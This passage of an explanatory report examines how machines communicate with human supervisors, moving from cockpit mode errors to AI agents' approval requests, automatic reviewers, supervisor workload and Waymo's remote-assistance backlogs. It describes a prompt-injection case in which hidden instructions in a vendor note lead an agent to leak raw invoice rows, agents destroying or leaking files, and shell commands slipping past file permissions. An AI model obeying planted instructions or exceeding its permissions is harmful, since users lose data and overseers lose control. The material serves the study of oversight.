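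Boeing then changed the software so that MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and is limited enough that pilots can override it with the control column. Boeing also updated the manuals and training. The software change went beyond improving a message by leaving pilots with much less to diagnose.

### Watching where pilots look

Accident reports describe crews who failed, so they do not show how often ordinary pilots overlook a mode. For *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this by giving 20 airline pilots a simulated flight with events that tested their understanding of the Boeing 737-300's flight management system. The pilots managed standard situations but had gaps in their knowledge that could matter in an emergency. For example, most did not disconnect the automatic throttle when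 they had to abandon a take-off, although it could have increased the thrust again.

Sarter and Woods later tested experienced A320 pilots in a full simulator in *Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent* (2000). They again found mode errors and "automation surprises", in which an aircraft does something its pilots did not expect. They concluded that a more independent aircraft creates more situations in which pilots can step in late or not at all. A pilot who gives fewer commands has fewer occasions to check what the aircraft is doing.

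In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used an eye tracker to find out whether pilots looked at the mode display. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, and the researchers also tested their knowledge of the modes. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check modes they had selected themselves or to notice automatic mode changes. At other times they looked at the display but did not work out what the mode meant for the aircraft's behaviour.

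These results suggest that "missed" covers more than one kind of failure. A more prominent signal might help a pilot who never looks at the display, but it would do little for one who looks and doesn't know what the mode does. The second pilot needs training, a simpler set of modes, or a display of what the aircraft will do next. The study did not compare displays or training courses, so it cannot show how much each would help.

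*Good Vibrations* (Sklar and Sarter, 1999) compared ways of notifying people flying a simulator of unexpected mode changes by sight, by vibration, or by both. With vibration, participants detected more of the changes and responded faster, and their visual tasks did not suffer. Because the task stayed the same, this is good evidence that the form of a message matters. But a vibration only signals that something has changed, so pilots still need to understand the modes.

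### After the displays and training changed

If poor messages cause these failures, competent crews should keep making the same mistake, and a better message should reduce it without extra training. Mistakes caused by poor vigilance should instead be more common among inexperienced or careless crews, and training should help even if the display stays the same.

The Strasbourg accident fits parts of both predictions. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism cited international data in which accidents were most frequent among pilots with 100 to 700 hours on their aircraft type, with a peak at 250. These are accident counts, which cannot show the risk without the number of hours flown at each level of experience. Some of the peak may reflect how many pilots were at that stage.

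According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the window was changed after the crash to show a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as −3300, and the main flight display now shows the selected rate or angle. Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who were new to the A320, which in most cases meant having fewer than 300 hours on it. It also fitted ground proximity warning systems to its whole fleet in 1992, and France made them compulsory the following year. Because these changes came so close together and such crashes are rare, the later safety record cannot show which helped most.

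US airlines installed ground proximity warnings between 1974 and 1976. In the five years before 1975, the United States averaged 2.8 accidents a year in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. At that rate, there would have been about 31 such accidents from 1979 to 1989, but there were three. The warnings may not account for the whole decline, because air traffic controllers also adapted their procedures to suit the system. Still, a tenfold fall is hard to explain by greater vigilance alone.

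The French government, by contrast, decided only to recommend the same equipment, after tests that began in 1975 produced many false alarms. Air Inter left it out of its A320s. The investigators later calculated that a warning would have sounded about 18 seconds before the impact. A trained crew takes 5 to 6 seconds on average to react, and the autopilot would have needed another 7 to stop the descent, leaving about 5 seconds to spare.

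The investigators did not conclude that the warning would have saved the aircraft. They described two scenarios with the same equipment. If the airline had tolerated false alarms and the crew had heard one for two minutes earlier in the approach, they would very probably have ignored the real warning too. If the airline had changed its speeds and routes to prevent false alarms and trained its pilots to climb whenever a warning sounded, the crew would very probably have responded.

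This comparison largely settles the dispute. Whether people respond to a message depends on their training, but also on what it has meant before, which the designers and the airline control. On the Royal Majesty, the letters SOL and DR had often appeared during brief, harmless interruptions. Telling the officers to be more careful would not have changed what they had learned from those interruptions. Designers should therefore work on the message and its false alarms first, then train people to respond to it. They should treat vigilance as a further safeguard and not rely on it to make up for a weak signal.

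### Five kinds of gap

The three cases contain five kinds of gap in the exchanges, and each kind needs a different remedy. For example, making an alarm louder does not clarify an ambiguous message, and a clear message does not help if it arrives a second before impact.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | The person who needs the information never receives it | The 737 MAX manuals did not mention MCAS | Add the message, or change the machine so that nobody needs it |
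| Ambiguous | People can easily take the message to mean something else | 33 as a rate of descent and 3.3 as an angle | Show the full value and its unit, and repeat it where the person checks the command |
| Unnoticed | The message is correct and understandable, but nobody takes it in | SOL and DR on a screen in the chart room | Put it where people work, use sound or vibration, and reduce false alarms |
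| Late | The message arrives when nobody can act on it | At Strasbourg, an automatic voice called out "two hundred" feet one second before the impact | Set the trigger by the time people need to notice, decide and act |
| Unconfirmed | The sender continues without evidence that the message got through | The GPS receiver marked its position as invalid, and the autopilot kept using it | Require an acknowledgement, and specify what happens without one |

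The seven fields for an exchange cover most of these gaps. An absent message has no entry, an ambiguous one has faulty content, a late one has the wrong trigger or deadline, and an unconfirmed one lacks an acknowledgement or a default on silence. But a designer could fill in all seven fields for the letters SOL and DR and still put them on a small screen in another room. The content field should therefore also specify the message's form and location, as Regulation 157 does for the takeover demand.

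The acknowledgement field must also be specified carefully. The second officer of the Royal Majesty acknowledged the lookouts' reports, but the ship continued on its course. A better confirmation would have required him to use what they reported, for example by finding the lights on the chart.

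## What a request for approval must show

On the Royal Majesty, the second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports without using them. Similarly, when an AI agent pauses before deleting a file or sending an email, the person may press "allow" without working out what will happen. Some designers would address this by giving the person more information, others by arranging the same information so that its meaning is easier to see. AI agents that ask before acting are a good way to test these remedies, because researchers can change the request without changing the action.

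### What coding agents ask about and show

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in use in April 2026 and found that 15 pause mid-task to ask for approval. Most ask about one command, or one call to an outside service, at a time. The requests vary widely in how much information they include.

| What the request shows | Where it appears |
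|---|---|
| A bare question, such as whether to allow this action | ChatGPT Actions, Manus |
| The text of the command | Claude Code, for commands |
| The command and why it is risky | Gemini CLI, when it asks for wider access |
| The changes to a file, line by line | Claude Code, for file edits; Devin, for finished code |
| A plan of the whole task | Devin |
| A summary that opens to show details | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

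Systems give the most information with the requests they make least often. The most common request is a single line containing a command, which a programmer may understand but most other people cannot.

Agents also differ in which actions they ask about. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares the default rules that six coding agents apply to their built-in file tools.

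| Agent | Changing a file in the project | Using files outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Goes ahead | Asks to read, may not write |
| OpenCode | Goes ahead | Asks |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | May not |
| Cursor | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | May not |

These rules do not apply to the shell, the text interface through which an agent can run any program on the computer. An agent that is not allowed to delete a file with its built-in tool can often delete it with a shell command. Five of the six agents therefore come with filters for dangerous-looking commands, but many different commands can delete a file, and a harmless-looking command can start a program that deletes it.

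Developers use separate settings for what an agent can do and when it must ask for approval. OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent Codex distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. Under the "on-request" policy, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval of every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic switched new sessions on its individual and team plans to "auto mode", in which a second model checks the actions (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

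An agent may not do what the name of a setting suggests. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents. With the relevant permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. An agent may therefore have taken an action that called for approval even if the supervisor received no request.

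### Approval rates and planted commands

Researchers often describe people as approving requests out of habit. As evidence, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. The figure comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an undated engineering article that does not give the period, the number of users or the kinds of request. In August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%.

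Neither figure shows by itself that users are careless. Let p be the share of requests that a user should refuse, a the share of good requests the user approves, and u the share of bad ones. The approval rate is then

(1 − p)a + pu.

If one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and a reviewer who approves everything approves 100%. The approval rate is therefore almost no evidence about u, the number that matters for safety. A high rate also doesn't show that a reviewer is tired. OpenAI reports that the automatic reviewer in Codex, which is software and can't tire, approves about 99% of the actions it checks.

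Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they don't approve everything by reflex. But a user may reject a plan because it is unsafe or because another approach would be better, so comparing plans with single commands doesn't isolate the effect of how a request is presented.

Planting a dangerous command measures u directly. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may refuse more often on their own computers. Even so, this is much stronger evidence that a line of command text is a poor safeguard than the approval rate is.

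### What 290 damage reports and 107 practitioners add

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents that destroyed, corrupted or leaked files, or could have done so, from February 2024 to March 2026. They classed user review as one of the causes in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. (Six reports fall into both groups.)

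Only the 31 directly concern the content of requests. Zhong and colleagues attribute automatic approval mainly to the number of requests, which can reach hundreds in a session, but people may also be more willing to turn off uninformative requests. Public reports show how an accurate request can be uninformative, but they cannot show how often requests fail, because people do not post complaints about requests that worked.

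In one example, a user told Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex asked to run a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the file again. The effect was to change "hello" to "replaced". Short commands can be just as hard to interpret. Approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever the script contains. A request may therefore need to show both the exact command and a description of its effect.

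Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about approval. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Some look mainly at one part, such as the file name (32%) or the command or title (25%). These are self-reports from an anonymous survey that did not test attention to real requests, and they probably overstate how carefully people read.

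The reasons people gave for their decisions are more useful to a designer. Most were more willing to approve an action that only reads data (98%) or has clearly bounded access (81%). Two thirds were less willing if the action did not fit the task. About three quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. To apply these tests, a reviewer has to know what the task allowed, what the action can affect and whether anyone can undo it, but often can't learn any of this from a line of command text.

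### A permitted action that completes a forbidden sequence

Some actions are wrong only because of what came before them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

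The file contains the rows that the user wanted to keep private, so emailing it to the auditor would complete a sequence that the user had forbidden. Nothing in the request looks wrong, though, because the agent may send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name.

As with the robot that reports only "linen loaded", the reviewer sees the same request whether the file contains totals or raw rows. A log of every step records that the agent selected the raw rows and wrote them to the file, but the reviewer has to find those two entries among perhaps a dozen, connect them to the attachment and remember the original restriction.

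Hossain and colleagues designed a screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes the connection for the reviewer. It quotes the user's restriction at the top and, below that, shows the file's history beside the exact email the agent would send. Just above the buttons, the ledger displays a statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the email would transfer it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries that support the statement. The ledger does not label the email a violation, so the reviewer still has to judge whether it is one.

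To write this statement, the software tracks where each file came from. When the agent creates a file, the software records the origins of everything the agent read to make it. This is cautious, because it includes documents the agent read but may not have used. Origins alone don't settle the invoice case, because a file of totals and a copy of the raw rows come from the same source. The software must also record how the agent made the file, such as by adding up the rows or copying them.

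### Four interfaces and 960 decisions

In November 2026 Hossain and colleagues reported an experiment that tested the effect of adding facts separately from the effect of arranging them. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log. The fourth was the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log.

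Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent working with email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six requests were legitimate and six violated the user's instructions. Some of the violations were visible, and others arose only in combination with earlier steps. Volunteers rated their own workload on a standard questionnaire with a maximum score of 100.

| Measure | Short description | Exact action | Full log | Ledger |
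|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Going from the short description to the full log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 points, about three quarters of the total improvement. It also more than doubled the time per decision, greatly increased workload and led to a few more refusals of legitimate requests.

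Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8 points. The ledger may therefore prevent many unsafe approvals, make no difference or cause slightly more.

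The main reason for this uncertainty is the small number of decisions. Even if every decision were independent, the standard error of the raw difference would be

√(0.325 × 0.675/120 + 0.242 × 0.758/120) ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8 points. A difference of 8.3 points is less than one and a half times that, so chance could plausibly produce it. The decisions are not in fact independent, because six come from each person and a lenient person tends to be lenient throughout. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.3 points would need about 455 unsafe requests per interface. That means at least 76 people judging six each, where this one had 20. The same rough calculation puts the larger improvement from the short description to the log between about 10 and 35 points, well clear of zero.

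The evidence for the ledger is slightly stronger on speed. Its users decided about 5.4 seconds faster than users of the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. They also scored higher on comprehension, but that interval includes zero. The evidence so far is good for adding the missing facts, but only encouraging and still weak for arranging them. A designer loses little by doing both, since the facts have to be on the screen before anyone can arrange them.

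The ledger did not help when a violation depended on a chain of several intermediate files. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. One sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, and Hossain and colleagues suggest using a diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead.

All the statements in the experiment's ledger were correct. The students who chose between unmanned vehicles were worse at noticing false figures when they also had a recommendation, and a confident summary could have the same effect. Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

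Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, a far higher share than most people will ever see. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and the volunteers' error rates stayed the same, replacing the short description with the ledger would prevent about three unsafe actions per 1,000 requests. It would also lead people to refuse 58 more legitimate requests and add nearly five hours of reading. That could be worthwhile for payments or confidential files but not for renaming a file, so a detailed request is justified only for actions that could do serious harm.

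### Five fields for the content

Based on the experiment and the practitioners' reasons, a sound request should contain five things. The table shows how they apply to the invoice file and the hospital robot beside the parked bed.

| Field | Invoice file | Parked bed |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original limit | "Summary totals only" | Do not touch a bed with a patient in it |
| The exact action | Send this version of report.csv to the auditor | Drive once through the gap beside this bed |
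| The combined effect | The auditor receives raw invoice rows, and nobody can take them back | The robot may touch the bed or get stuck and block the corridor |
| The supporting record | The log entries for selecting the rows and writing the file | A picture with its age, and a gap of 72 cm, give or take 3 |
| What is unknown | Whether a program outside the log also changed the file | Whether the bed is occupied |

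The request should quote the original limit word for word, because a paraphrase could already contain the mistake. Sometimes the user never stated a limit. Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions depend on facts about the user that are not in the instructions and that even a perfect model could not supply. When no limit covers the action, the request should state this so that the reviewer knows to set one and not just check for a breach.

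An approval covers only the exact action shown in the request. If the agent changes the recipient or the file after the reviewer has agreed, the software must request approval again. One practitioner in the study by Salerno and colleagues described an agent doing something different from what they expected when they approved the action.

The request should state the combined effect, which the reviewer would otherwise have to work out from the other fields. This statement should include whether anyone can reverse the action, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. The reviewer can check it against the supporting record, which should come from software that logs what the agent did, since the agent's own account may be wrong.

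Designers are most likely to leave out what is unknown, because an incomplete record looks much like a clean one. Hossain and colleagues designed the software behind the ledger to return one of three results: allowed, violation or unknown. In a test with 120 violations, it detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. With only two possible results, it would have had to classify those six as allowed or as violations without evidence. When the researchers withheld part of the log, it detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

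### Who writes the warning and what an answer covers

These five fields describe only the content of the exchange. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) covers much of the rest. A harness is the program around a language model that carries out the model's actions, prompts the user for approval and shows the user what happened. Joshi built one, tried ten others by hand and wrote down 30 design decisions, each with rules that a developer can test.

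An approval request must show the harness's own warning before anything the agent wrote. Otherwise, the supervisor could read a reassuring explanation of a dangerous command before seeing the warning. The harness should also display hidden characters as codes, because such characters can disguise a command.

Automatic reviewers differ in whether they see the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its checker judges an action, so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the agent's visible updates along with the request. When Anthropic included both the agent's messages and the results of its tools, the checker did worse on a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. That supports Joshi's rule, although the set was small and people may react to explanations differently.

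Joshi lets developers decide how to match an answer to its request, but some methods are safer than others. If a harness keeps only a single "current request", a person who answers one request may approve another that has just replaced it. Giving each request its own identifier, which the answer must match, prevents this, and four of the harnesses Joshi tried do so. The hazard analysis of the hospital robot led to the same solution for the command "proceed".

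A stop must withdraw every open request. If somebody stops the agent and then clicks "allow" on a request still on the screen, the click must do nothing. The harness must also tell the agent that nobody refused the action. In a case Joshi describes, the agent received the stop as a refusal with an instruction not to try again, which would turn a pause into a permanent prohibition. Closing the program can cause the same confusion if the program sends "cancel" on the person's behalf.

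Withdrawing a request does not stop an action that somebody has already approved. When Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in one mode of the harness, the harness immediately reported that the command had been aborted, but the command ran to the end in all three attempts. A system should therefore report a stop only when it has evidence that the action has ended.

Joshi's rule is that if a person does not respond to a request, the harness never answers for them. It waits, perhaps with one reminder, and four of the five other harnesses whose behaviour Joshi recorded wait without a limit. This is safe but can stall work overnight. If the task started on a schedule with nobody present, the harness should refuse the action at once and give the absence of a person as the reason, so that the agent can look for another way to do the work.

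Many agents also offer an "always allow" button, which turns an answer about one action into a rule for later ones. Joshi requires the harness to show what such a rule covers before saving it, and to store it where the agent cannot change it. People also need to be able to revoke permission they have given. Michael and Roesner could not find a way in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to revoke an old session's access to a folder. The scope of a refusal can also be unclear. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate answers for rejecting one action and rejecting the whole approach, since an agent told only that one command is forbidden may try another with the same effect.

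Joshi's evidence is thin. The tests covered one harness, written by the person who set the rules, and Joshi did not rerun some sections, including the one on approval requests, in the final assessment. But each rule prevents a specific failure that is easy to understand, and most add only a few lines to the screen, so developers have little reason to wait for better data.

### Asking less and confining the agent

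If people approve most requests and miss many dangerous ones, a designer could instead limit what the agent can do and make its mistakes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS for this purpose. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed so the agent can undo a mistake. While the agent works, YoloFS asks the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a login key.

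With YoloFS, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks that had hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the agent thought the changes served the task, but they were still pending the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had fewer questions to answer.

YoloFS also improves the requests that remain. Suppose an agent builds a program that includes malicious code from elsewhere. An ordinary request shows a routine build command, and the user approves it. YoloFS lets the build start and then asks whether the build may read the user's login key, which is much easier for the user to judge. It can do this because it observes effects on files, whatever command causes them.

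Undoing changes on the computer cannot retrieve information that has left it, such as the email to the auditor. Leaks made up 17% of the confirmed harms and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed. Hossain and colleagues therefore also used the software behind the ledger as a gate that blocks violations and unknown cases without asking anyone. They tested it with two small language models as agents, running 120 attacks on each. The gate reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. When part of the log was missing, however, the gate blocked so many unknown cases that only 77% of legitimate tasks were completed.

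An automatic reviewer is a less rigid form of confinement. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers caught 13.6% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer had let through, so adding a human check based on the same command text would have raised the share caught only from 89% to 89.6%.

The automatic reviewer is weakest at judging consent. It missed 17% of the 52 real actions that went beyond users' wishes. Usually it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the change's shared history. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

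Confinement should be the first choice for actions that are reversible or that a clear rule forbids, because neither kind needs a person's judgement in the moment. Requests for approval are better kept for actions that nobody can undo and that the user's instructions neither clearly permit nor clearly forbid. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which the gate handles clear violations and a person receives the unknown cases with a list of the missing evidence. A line of command text is least adequate in such cases, and asking the person to read for half a minute is easiest to justify.

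## How many requests a supervisor can handle, and who decides when to ask

A supervisor who spends half a minute reading each request can answer at most 120 an hour. Some designers want a system to ask whenever it is unsure, so that a person settles every doubtful case. Others want it to act within set limits while a person watches and steps in if necessary. The choice depends partly on how often each system asks, how long an answer takes and how many systems share one supervisor.

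### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can manage at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum (the neglect time, NT) and how much attention it then needs (the interaction time, IT). The formula is

FO = NT/IT + 1,

where the 1 stands for the robot that is getting attention.

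Suppose each of the hospital's twelve robots asks four questions an hour and an answer takes 45 seconds. In every 15 minutes, a robot works alone for 14.25 minutes and needs the supervisor for 0.75, so the fan-out is 14.25/0.75 + 1 = 20. With twelve robots, she is busy 12/20, or 60%, of the time.

Twenty robots would be too many in practice, because the hospital's supervisor would have no time for anything else and the robots would have to send requests in perfect rotation. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, she could manage 14 robots.

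Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a designer can increase neglect time by slowing a robot down, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Interactions also take longer as robots are added, because the person has to recall what each one was doing. A fan-out calculated from a trial with three robots may therefore be too high for twelve. They suggested measuring fan-out directly by giving someone more robots than he or she can use and counting at intervals how many are working acceptably.

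Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a machine spends waiting (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

A machine may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. If the hospital's robots wait 45 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from 20 to 10.5, fewer than she has. The formula treats waiting as if it took her time, which it doesn't, so Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a cautious upper limit, not a forecast.

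In a simulation used to test the idea, one operator supervised four highly autonomous drones attacking air defences. Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. Under management by exception, where the drones needed less from the operator, predicted capacity still fell by 36%. These figures are a model's predictions, since the number of drones never changed. Still, they give reason to doubt that a system which acts within limits makes few demands on its supervisor.

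### When the questions triple

Now suppose a burst pipe closes several corridors and each robot needs to ask twelve questions an hour. That would be 144 questions in total, but the supervisor can answer only 80. The fan-out falls to 5/0.75, or about 6.7. At any moment, six or seven robots are working or getting an answer, and the other five or six are queued. Each waits about four minutes before she turns to it.

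The queue stops growing at that point because a robot asks no new questions while it waits for an answer. An AI agent that continues with other work while it waits can keep asking. If 144 questions an hour kept arriving, the backlog would grow by 64 every hour.

Some questions have to wait even on a normal day, because several may arrive together. If questions arrive at random from a large number of machines and the answers vary randomly in length, the average time from question to answer is

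s/(1 − ρ),

where s is the average time an answer takes and ρ is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With 45-second answers, this comes to just under two minutes at 60% and seven and a half minutes at 90%. Twelve robots would wait somewhat less, but delays still rise steeply as the supervisor approaches full capacity.

How much harm a delay does depends on the robot's default action when it gets no answer. The robot with the chilled medicine could wait three minutes before the detour stopped being useful. In a four-minute queue, that limit passes before the supervisor sees the question. If the robot then takes the detour, the medicine arrives just in time. If it stands still, the medicine is late and the corridor stays blocked. If it tries the gap, it may hit an occupied bed when no one has reviewed the decision and the supervisor is least able to watch. The system should also remove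 expired questions from the queue, as Fong's did, or the supervisor will spend 45 seconds on a decision the robot has already made.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, ran into this problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo uses remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives a car information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the confirmation requests came in a spike, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

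SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, gave a harsher account after a public hearing in March 2026. It reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. The same surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and in one case the city waited almost an hour for a response.

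Both accounts can be true, because cars can cross thousands of intersections correctly while others block the road waiting for an answer. An average workload would not have predicted the trouble, because the blackout gave many cars the same reason to ask at the same time. If a power failure made all twelve hospital robots ask at once, the last would get its answer after nine minutes, even if the supervisor had been idle until then. Designers should look for events that would make the whole fleet ask the same question at once, and calculate the resulting queue.

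The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one car might first require moving another. A queue that treats each car separately would not account for this dependency. Smith also questioned what a car does by default while it waits for help. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state is at level 4 on the scale engineers use for driving automation, where the system must manage failures without a driver. One that pauses in a live traffic lane is arguably only at level 3.

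During the blackout, Waymo suspended its service, directed cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves. It then announced software updates that give cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. At the hearing, it also reported more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing urgent problems.

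Asking fewer questions should shorten the queue, but whether it makes the roads safer depends on how often the remote workers' answers changed what a car was about to do. If they rarely did, the checks mainly caused delay. Waymo has not published how often answers changed a car's action, and at the hearing it declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars. Without that ratio, the city cannot calculate whether the next blackout would produce another backlog.

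### A wrong answer in Austin

A prompt answer can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) confirms one such case in its preliminary findings. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

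The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and one case cannot show how often remote workers answer wrongly. Waymo's software also has a wider problem with school buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator began investigating whether an earlier software update had worked, because most of the reported violations occurred after Waymo said it had completed the update. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 incidents.

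In the January case, the car had correctly stopped, and the remote worker's answer led it to move again. Asking a person is therefore not always the cautious choice. Where a mistake could injure a child, a designer could require a second person to agree before the car moves, or treat a remote worker's "No" as a reason to check again rather than as permission to go.

### Setting the threshold

The costs and benefits of asking can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability that the machine would decide wrongly on its own, and h the harm from a wrong decision. Let q be the share of wrong decisions that the supervisor corrects, r the share of right decisions that she spoils, and c the cost of interrupting her and waiting. Asking is worthwhile if

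pqh > (1 − p)rh + c.

Suppose a machine decides correctly 99% of the time, and the supervisor corrects 90% of its mistakes but wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions. Asking her about everything prevents 0.9 mistakes per hundred decisions and adds 0.99, so it makes the results slightly worse, even ignoring the time she spends. A reliable machine should therefore ask only about cases where it is much more likely than usual to be wrong. The share of mistakes she corrects also depends on what the request shows her, because people who see only a line of command text catch few dangerous actions.

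Uncertainty alone is a poor reason for a robot to ask. The robot beside the parked bed would fail to fit about one time in six. If the bed is empty and a failed attempt wastes two minutes, asking saves at most 20 seconds on average and takes 45 seconds of the supervisor's time. If a patient is in the bed, the same uncertainty justifies a question, because h now includes an injury. A longer queue also raises c, so a question worth asking on a quiet morning may not be worth asking during a burst pipe.

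Foster (2026) likewise argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that escalation rules must balance the burden of interruption against the risk of acting alone, and that irreversible actions need stronger justification. The table applies risk and reversibility to the hospital.

| Action | Worst likely result | Can anyone undo it? | Rule for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
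| Take a detour through open corridors | A few minutes lost | Yes | Go ahead and log it |
| Squeeze past an unattended trolley | The robot gets stuck | Yes, with help | Announce it, then go ahead unless stopped |
| Squeeze past an occupied bed | A patient is injured | No | Ask, and take the detour if nobody answers |
| Enter a ward that may be closed | An infection spreads | No | Stay out, and ask only if there is no other way to deliver |

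Under these rules, the robot asks about few actions, and it never takes an irreversible action just because the supervisor hasn't replied. A designer can still misjudge an action in advance. For example, they might class squeezing past a trolley as harmless without considering that someone could leave an oxygen cylinder on it.

The agent could instead decide when to ask, which would cover situations that the designer didn't list. But it will not ask about a mistake it doesn't detect. Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits in a small, trusted mechanism outside the agent, so that a forbidden action cannot happen whatever the agent decides. Errors in the agent's judgement within those limits then matter less. Foster argues for how such systems should be designed but does not test these rules.

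### The Oversight Game

A machine could also learn when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an AI agent and a human. At each step, an existing agent, left unaltered, proposes an action. A separate control layer then chooses to "play" (act) or "ask", and the human, without knowing that choice, chooses to "trust" or "oversee".

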